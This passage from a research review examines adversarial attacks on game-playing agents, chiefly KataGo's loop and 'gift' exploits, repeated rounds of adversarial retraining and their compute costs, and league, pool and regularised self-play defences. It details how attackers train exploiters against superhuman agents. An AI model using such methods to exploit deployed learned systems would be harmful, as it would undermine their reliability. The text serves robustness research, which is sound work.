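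The copy that faced only the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker, a common problem when new training overwrites weights that an old skill depends on. The other copy lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, about nine percentage points more than before. The blinded runner lost 78% of such games, so this copy evidently hadn't just learned to ignore its opponent. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that help against normal blockers but are easy for an adversary to manipulate. Giving up those cues would make the runner somewhat worse against normal blockers.

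With mixed training, the runner gains 77 points against this adversary and loses 9 against the normal blocker, so the training is a net improvement if more than 9 / (77 + 9) ≈ 10% of opponents use the attack. But new adversaries trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. They lay flat and tripped the runner, whereas the original made the runner fall without touching it.

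The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so retraining didn't create the weakness to tripping. Retraining did seem to stop the runner from being confused by a fallen opponent, since the attacker now had to physically block it. Gleave and colleagues therefore thought a larger version of this defence was promising, but they tested only one runner for one round. Researchers have since tested the defence for much longer on KataGo.

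### Loop positions in KataGo's training

In mid-December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions where an attack on a loop was under way. KataGo plays both sides from there, so it learns how such fights end without facing the adversary. According to Wang and colleagues, Wu chose the positions by hand from their adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting versions, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes. Like the matched pairs in the activation study, these versions differ in one feature, which here decides the fight.

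The original adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. By May 2023, it won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against the retrained KataGo playing without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits. Three KataGo architectures improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data, which suggests that the data mattered more than the architecture.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against retrained KataGo networks, for another 1,155 days of V100 time. The adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing loops, though in the game they published, the loop was in the middle of one side instead of the corner. It had also become more specialised, and its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

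A defence can therefore look much stronger than it is if researchers test it only against an old adversary. This may be true of the hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, because its better results are against the existing cyclic adversary.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. They trained an adversary for several months against successive KataGo releases. The adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. The adversary's stones inside the loop formed nearly the same shape every time, and the researchers suspected that retraining had left KataGo with fewer weaknesses to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, who had learned to play the original attack himself, needed more than 20 attempts to copy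 this one against KataGo with 512 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. The adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds bigger, oblong loops. It won 75% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The attack with bigger loops also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. Pelrine copied that attack on his third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits. The earlier adversary had settled on a difficult method when an easier one was available, so its narrow style didn't mean that KataGo had only a narrow weakness left.

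### The gift attack

The December 2023 network had another weakness that didn't involve loops. Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, from before it relied on loops, and trained it for another 1,697 V100 days. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against the network playing at 512 visits. They estimate that the network already plays better than any human at 64 visits.

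The attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position and so prevents endless games. It works like this:

1. KataGo places a stone next to one of its own, although the adversary can capture both. This is the gift.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo needs to capture that stone in return, but this would restore the position from before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
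4. One of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

The gift wouldn't help KataGo even without the superko rule. KataGo's input marks moves that the rule currently forbids, but when KataGo makes the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the input probably doesn't mark it yet.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes KataGo's gift as inexplicable. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu says he thinks the network learned that the shape is safe but never learned the rare exception. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the shape is harmless, and the choice of superko rule almost never affects the right move. Some versions of the rule would allow the recapture because they also take into account whose turn it is, but when Wu changed the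 rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. He explains the network's errors on loops in much the same way.

It takes less search to fix this mistake than to fix mistakes with loops, because the damage comes only two or three moves later. Pelrine could reproduce the attack when KataGo didn't search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The attack requires KataGo to rate the gift highly enough to play it without searching far enough to see what follows, which is hard to arrange by hand.

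Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from these games, so the training on loops probably didn't cause the weakness. After he added such positions to the training data, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues don't report training a new gift adversary against that network, so it's unclear whether the fix covers other versions of the attack.

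### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add only attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tested whether repeated attack and defence would eventually use up the possible attacks. They started with the original adversary and the 2022 KataGo network that it beats, then ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the victim with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the new victim.

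Using 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. With at least 16 visits, it typically beat all the earlier adversaries as well. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped it avoid the forgetting seen in the runner. The adversaries' data did not go back that far, yet the new adversaries could still beat earlier victims. Both sides therefore improved rather than cycling through strategies, as learners can in rock-paper-scissors, but the victims remained vulnerable.

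The defence also weakened the victim somewhat in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits, though that victim was still much stronger than any human player.

The adversaries attacked loops in every round, but varied how they did it:

- In round 1, the adversary kept a small living group inside the loop and led the victim to build a loop with an eye.
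- In round 2, the inner group became very large.
- In rounds 4 to 6, the adversary claimed territory first and let the victim invade, which cut off a small group and formed the loop around it.
- In rounds 7 and 8, the inner group involved ko fights.
- In round 9, the adversary settled on a small, diamond-shaped inner group.

A person can counter all of these attacks the same way, by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the loop. Tseng and colleagues think that anyone who can beat one of the attacks could almost certainly beat them all. The ninth victim had trained against all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

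The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 won few games against their victims once the victims used more than minimal search. But the ninth adversary beat those same victims even when they searched with 4,096 visits, so the defence had not succeeded. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor methods.

#### Attackers who join late

The ninth adversary had trained against every successive victim, which an outside attacker might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final victim.

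The first adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary. It leaves many of its stones in atari, where the victim could capture them on the next move, while leading the victim to build a long loop held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a strong connection because, if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can still connect through the point beside it. At the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint. The victim connects the joint and loses the whole loop, which it could have saved by capturing one of the stones in atari.

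This adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, concludes that the victim is easy to attack until it uses a lot of search. The second adversary, which begins by passing several times, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both adversaries won some games against the victim at 512 visits even with no search of their own, so neither was winning just by searching more than the victim.

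### What attack and defence cost

The table combines results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues. "Extra training" is the V100 time for the latest stage of the attack. The next column gives the adversary's total training, including training carried over from earlier adversaries, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Adversary | Extra training (V100 days) | Total as share of victim's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
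|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 2,223 | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, retrained | 1,155 | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same inner shape | 1,098 | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger loops | 293 | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Ninth victim | Ninth adversary | 1,005 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
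| Ninth victim | Stones in atari | 1,237 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Ninth victim | Passes first | 211 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The first share is 10% rather than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.

These shares make attacks seem to need little compute because they are measured against everything that went into the victim, including years of ordinary Go training. The ninth victim's total even includes the compute used to train the first eight adversaries. But during the nine rounds alone, training the adversaries took 5,114 V100 days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victims. In round 4, the victim needed 8 V100 days and its new adversary 1,195.

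Defending against a known attack takes little effort, but finding the next one takes much more. This doesn't necessarily favour the defender, because a defender who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them must also search for attacks, and must find every serious one, while an attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues propose faster ways of finding attacks as one route to better defences.

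They also define a victim's robustness in terms of training cost. With adversaries limited to the same amount of computing per move as the victim π, one version is

R(π) = the least compute that can train an adversary to win at least half its games against π

A successful attack shows that R(π) is no higher than the resources the attack used, but a failed attack shows very little, because a different starting point or more training might have worked. The original adversary made little progress for hundreds of V100 days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with search. The adversary that leaves stones in atari also stopped improving, but nobody can tell from its training curve whether it would have had a similar breakthrough with more training.

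Another way to defend a victim is to let it search more during play. Tseng and colleagues found that a victim needs more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to beat a superhuman copy of itself whose search stays fixed, even though amateurs can beat those adversaries.

### Particular shapes or the general concept

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the victims don't generalise well from one kind of loop to another. The May 2024 network is good evidence for this. Wu's new positions nearly eliminated one attack, but 293 days of further training produced another that worked better than the first had.

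Another possibility is that the defences are working and only need more data. The nine-round victims got steadily better through round 4 at beating the adversary with the constant inner shape, although none of them had trained against it. That adversary won only 5% of games against the ninth victim. Learning from some loops must therefore have helped the victims with others, but this improvement stopped after round 4.

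The proportion of adversarial games in training may matter too. The ninth adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. KataGo had started only a few tenths of a percent of its games from loop positions, while the nine-round victims played 18% of theirs against an adversary. That could explain why the ninth adversary's attack transferred better to KataGo's network than the attack trained against that network transferred to the nine-round victims, though the two adversaries also differed in skill.

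KataGo also learned faster the second time. After Wu added the first loop positions, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall dramatically, but the fall after the February 2024 additions was quicker. KataGo may have been building on what it already knew about loops. But the new positions may also have been easier to learn, because the adversary behind them made nearly the same shape in every game.

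Win rates against new adversaries can't distinguish between these explanations, because an adversary exploits whatever the victim still gets wrong. Suppose there are 108 kinds of loop, as a simplified version of Wu's list implies, and a network judges 100 of them correctly. An adversary that can steer the game toward one of the other eight might still win almost every time.

A better experiment would train networks on some kinds of loop and test them on others. The network is learning something general if its error on unfamiliar kinds falls steadily as training covers more kinds, and is learning them one at a time if its error falls only on the kinds in the training data. Activations could also help distinguish these two cases. Retrained KataGo checkpoints process one loop position differently from the original network, but nobody has shown that they respond in a common way to many kinds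 of loop.

For now, the most likely explanation seems to be that the victims generalised only partially. They learned to resist attacks similar to those they had seen, but did not learn the simple idea that lets a person deal with all of them.

It is less clear whether more data would close the gap. In 2023, Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that their retrained adversary would need about 10,000 V100 days to win 90% of its games at 4,096 visits. They thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take an impractical amount of compute. By May 2024, KataGo had received 4.7 times as much of this training as the network they tested, but the next successful attack took only a quarter as much extra compute. That attack started from their retrained adversary and used better settings, so the comparison doesn't prove that KataGo had become easier to attack, but it gives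 little reason to think that attacks were becoming impractical.

### KataGo since May 2024

There appear to be no published tests of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against newly trained adversaries. Tseng and colleagues stopped at the May 2024 network because the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month would have required changes to their attack software.

Since then, KataGo's training site has announced a very strong, larger network, in April 2026, and self-play began switching to transformers in late August. The site's strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. The site bases its ratings only on games between KataGo networks, so the ratings can't reveal a weakness that all of these networks share.

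The new design may not solve the problem, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to loop attacks. A first test would need fairly little compute. Researchers could play the existing adversaries against the new networks and then resume training the most successful adversary. If this again took 293 V100 days, it would take about three weeks on eight A6000 graphics cards, by Tseng and colleagues' conversion. It would probably take longer because the new networks are larger.

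## Training against many opponents or toward equilibrium

Retraining protects an agent against known attacks. Other methods change the original training, either by giving the agent many different opponents or by steering it toward an equilibrium. Plain self-play trains an agent only on games against its latest version. If agents trained by the other methods resist new adversaries much better than plain self-play agents do, self-play probably causes some of the weakness. If they lose just as badly, the problem more likely lies with learned game agents in general.

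Training against past opponents is not enough by itself to make an agent robust. Gleave and colleagues' robots had trained against older versions of their opponents, and many still lost to adversaries.

### Pools of best responses

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles, a method that builds up a pool of policies for each player. It repeats four steps:

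1. Play the two pools against each other and record the average result of every pairing in a table.
2. Choose a mixture of the policies in each pool, for example the Nash equilibrium of the game that the table describes.
3. Keep these mixtures fixed and train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

Training against all past policies with equal weight gives fictitious play, while training against just the newest policy means that each version learns only to beat the one before it.

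Suppose both players' pools in rock-paper-scissors contain only rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added to both pools. With only rock and paper available, both players would always choose paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once the pools contain all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. An agent that learned only to beat its predecessor would instead return to rock.

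The pool had to include every strategy in the game before it was safe. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this is the worst case and that many games seem to need far fewer strategies. But in a game as large as Go, even a small fraction of the strategies would be too many.

Step 3 is the same procedure used to train an adversary, so training against a pool can correct a weakness only if one of the Step 3 runs finds it. The attack on KataGo showed that even one successful run can take a lot of compute. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) note in *DiffFP* that when compute is limited, researchers have to cut each run short, which fills the pool with poorly trained policies.

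Lanctot and colleagues also warn that responses to an equilibrium mixture may play badly in parts of the game that the mixture never reaches. They therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum probability, which keeps old opponents in use but doesn't create new ones. If 50 policies share 10% of the probability equally, each appears in at least 0.2% of games.

### Leagues with dedicated exploiters

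AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind built for the strategy video game *StarCraft II* in 2019, trained in a league of agents with different jobs. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds:

- Main agents play against themselves and all past players in the league. They meet a past player more often if it beats them more often, so one that wins 60% of its games appears six times as often as one that wins 10%.
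- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The exploiters periodically restart from the same network the main agents started from, which had learned to imitate human players. Restarting encourages them to find different strategies. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a player who has mastered ground units will do worse at first after switching to air units, and is very unlikely to discover a good air strategy through random variation. An attack on a loop in Go is similarly hard for self-play to discover, since it takes many coordinated moves before it succeeds.

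In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed parts of the league and measured exploitability by scoring how well each league as a whole did against the others. A league with only main agents scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 62%.

They also compared ways of choosing opponents for the main agents. Plain self-play produced an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 from the mixture of methods that AlphaStar used. But agents trained by plain self-play won an average of only 46% of games against their most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the mixture. They had therefore forgotten more of what they had learned, a difference that the Elo ratings barely reflected.

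These results favour leagues, but they come from testing agents against opponents from the same experiments, so a weakness that none of those opponents had found would not affect the scores. AlphaStar also ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server, where its opponents didn't know who they were playing. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, these games don't directly measure how well it would do against someone who could play it repeatedly to look for a weakness.

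### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Regularised self-play keeps a single current opponent but changes the reward. In the version behind DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, a player who takes action a while the opponent takes action b receives

r′ = r(a, b) − η log(π(a) / ρ(a)) + η log(π_opp(b) / ρ_opp(b))

Here r is the game's ordinary reward, π is the player's policy and ρ is a reference policy. The player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and gains reward for choosing it less often. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward, so the game remains zero-sum. The number η sets the strength of the penalty.

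Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors policy, which plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Suppose the opponent has the same policy, and the reference plays each move a third of the time. With η = 0.5, the player's own penalty changes the value of each move as follows:

| Move | Probability | Ordinary value | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
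| Paper | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.06 |

Learning makes a move more common if its value is above the policy's average. Without the penalty, scissors is below the average of 0, so it becomes even rarer, although the player will soon need it against an opponent who plays more paper. With the penalty, scissors is above the average of −0.03, so it becomes more common. The policy still shifts toward paper, but the penalty pulls it back toward the centre.

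With very small learning steps, plain self-play circles the centre, and the penalty makes it spiral inward. Near the centre, even η = 0.1 shrinks the distance to about a third with each loop. Without the penalty, larger steps can make the policy spiral outward. When Savcı ran plain self-play on this game for 5,000 steps, the final policies had a combined exploitability of 1.999 out of a maximum of 2. DeepNash's method reduced it to 0.0012.

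As a side effect, the penalty moves the equilibrium toward the reference. If the reference is the policy in the table and η = 0.2, the penalised game settles at 0.326 rock, 0.386 paper and 0.288 scissors, which has an exploitability of 0.06. Solving the game again with this new policy as the reference lowers the exploitability to about 0.03, and a third round lowers it to just under 0.01. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that repeating this process leads to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact solution, which a neural network can only approximate.

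*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which was trained with the method to play Stratego, a game in which each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs. The researchers describe it as robust against opponents who try to exploit it, but these win rates can't establish that. The researchers didn't try to minimise exploitability directly, because estimating a best response during training is intractable in a game this large.

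### Exact measurements in games with hidden information

In smaller games, researchers can compute the best response exactly, so the result doesn't depend on the skill of a trained exploiter. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* for five games: a form of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see all of their opponent's moves. The games have millions of situations that a player can distinguish.

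Response pools, fictitious play and DeepNash's method did not outperform simpler policy-gradient methods in self-play over 7,000 training runs. These simpler methods increase the probability of actions that turn out well, limit the size of each update and reward the policy for staying somewhat random.

The reward for randomness acts much like a penalty for moving away from a uniform reference, so the simple methods are a mild form of regularised self-play. The result suggests that a well-chosen correction can work as well as a whole pool of opponents, but it doesn't show that self-play needs no correction. Rudolph and colleagues think earlier comparisons may have made self-play look worse than it is, partly because researchers used too little randomness.

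### A game where plain self-play was hardest to exploit

Savcı compared five training methods on four board games in which both players see everything. None of the agents used search. After training each agent, he froze it and trained a new opponent to exploit it. The table shows how often this opponent won, so lower figures are better.

| Game | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play | Fixed reference | Reference reset periodically | Running-average reference |
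|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 86% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 86% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 58% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex (11×11) | 93% | 96% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

The fourth method is the one DeepNash uses. The last is Savcı's own method, GARIP, which uses the average of the agent's past policies as its reference. Both made agents much harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello. But in Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game on a 3×4 board, plain self-play did best, and it beat GARIP's agent 59% to 40% in head-to-head play.

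Savcı's explanation is that plain self-play doesn't cycle in Animal Shogi, so a penalty only makes it harder to learn to play well. The exploiter's win rate against plain self-play supports this. In Animal Shogi it fell steadily during training, from 52% to 35% and then 28%, while in Connect Four and Othello it stayed high throughout.

This is good evidence that plain self-play isn't always the most exploitable method. The evidence about cycling is weaker, because only one of the four games behaved this way. A win rate that stays high could also mean that the agent is learning slowly or has a weakness that its training never exposes.

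The exploiters trained for only 400 updates, compared with 1,000 for most victims and 10,000 for the Hex victims. A stronger exploiter might have won far more than 25% of its games in Animal Shogi. KataGo, for example, looks very robust to any opponent that hasn't trained long enough to find the attack on loops.

### New exploiters beat every method in Street Fighter

A 2026 Princeton thesis by Zihan Ding, also called *Reinforcement Learning*, reports a test with a much stronger exploiter in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, with both players controlling the same character. For each training method, the researchers froze the highest-rated agent and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. The table gives separate results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

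| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo rating | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning together | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Response pool | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The first method is the closest to plain self-play, because each agent learns only against the other's current version. On the left side, the league's agent is rated 600 points higher than the first method's, so it should win about 97% of games between the two. Yet a new exploiter trained to beat the league's agent won 94% of games, compared with 96% against the first method's agent, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

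The experiment also included an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent. An exploiter beat it in 99% of games on both sides, so an agent can be extremely exploitable without any self-play. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

These comparisons have limits. The league had about 14 times as many training steps as the two agents learning together, so any benefit may come from the extra training. The pools, the league and the other methods all started from a policy trained against the built-in opponent, so they may have inherited the same weaknesses. Finally, win rates near 100% can hide differences between agents, because two agents that both lose 95% of games may have taken very different amounts of training to exploit.

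### Training with a population of opponents

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained each victim against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The victim and the opponents took turns learning, and every opponent trained for as many timesteps as the victim. After the victim's training ended, Czempin and Gleave trained new adversaries against it.

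The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million timesteps of training, on average, to start beating victims that had trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as long to start beating victims that had trained with 80 opponents.

The larger population made the attack harder in absolute terms, but it also required 81 times as much training. The victim and its opponents used 81 × 25 million = 2,025 million timesteps, so an attack of just under 30 million took only about 1.5% as much training as the defence, compared with up to 60% for self-play.

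The second game, Simple Push, needed a much smaller population. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Adversaries failed in the original game but succeeded once Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals at each step. An adversary in the role of the informed player then got almost twice the return of a self-play opponent.

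The signals don't affect the game, so an ideal player would ignore them. This experiment therefore tests whether victims are easier to exploit when the adversary controls more of their input, and does so more cleanly than comparing humanoids with ants. Training against just two opponents removed most of the weakness, and using up to 16 didn't clearly help further. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, Go might need a very large population, since even attacks on loops come in many forms.

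#### How the exploiter's training changes the ranking

In Laser Tag, which method looks more robust depends on the measure. Adversaries took longer to start beating the population-trained victims, but then kept improving and eventually beat them on average. Against self-play victims, adversaries succeeded sooner, but their average performance got worse after about 20 million timesteps. The results after 50 million timesteps alone would make self-play look more robust.

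Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play victims was unstable. The victims' weights didn't change, so a later adversary's failure doesn't undo an earlier one's success. It is therefore better to judge a victim by the strongest adversary found at any point, and to report how much training that adversary needed. A fair comparison would also give each defence the same total training, including its opponents' training.

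These experiments suggest that exploitability is probably not limited to plain self-play. Every method tested in Street Fighter produced agents that lost to a new exploiter, and the agent trained without self-play also lost to one. The training method affects how much training an attack needs and, in some games, how often a modest exploiter wins. None of these experiments tested a Go program as strong as KataGo, so they can't show whether a league or a penalty would have prevented its errors on loops.

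### Activations under different training methods

None of the studies cited here compares activations between agents trained by plain self-play and agents trained with pools, leagues, populations or penalties. Czempin and Gleave had both self-play and population-trained victims but measured only returns. Wang and colleagues compared activations across KataGo checkpoints, but all of these came from self-play, including those with added loop positions.

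*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports that a population-trained agent for the video game mode Capture the Flag represented high-level knowledge about the game. But this finding doesn't show how the agent's activations change when it faces an adversary.

Laser Tag would be a good place to start because it is small and Czempin and Gleave have published their code. Researchers could train several victims with each method, using the same network design, then train adversaries against all of them. Each victim would need its own reference set of activations from normal play. Activation patching could then show whether the unusual activations contribute to the victim's defeats.

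If self-play-trained and population-trained victims showed similar changes in activations, and these contributed equally to their losses, self-play would be an unlikely cause. If the changes were much weaker or less harmful in population-trained victims, a lack of varied opponents would be a better explanation. Without this comparison, no one can attribute the unusual activations in the robots and KataGo to self-play.
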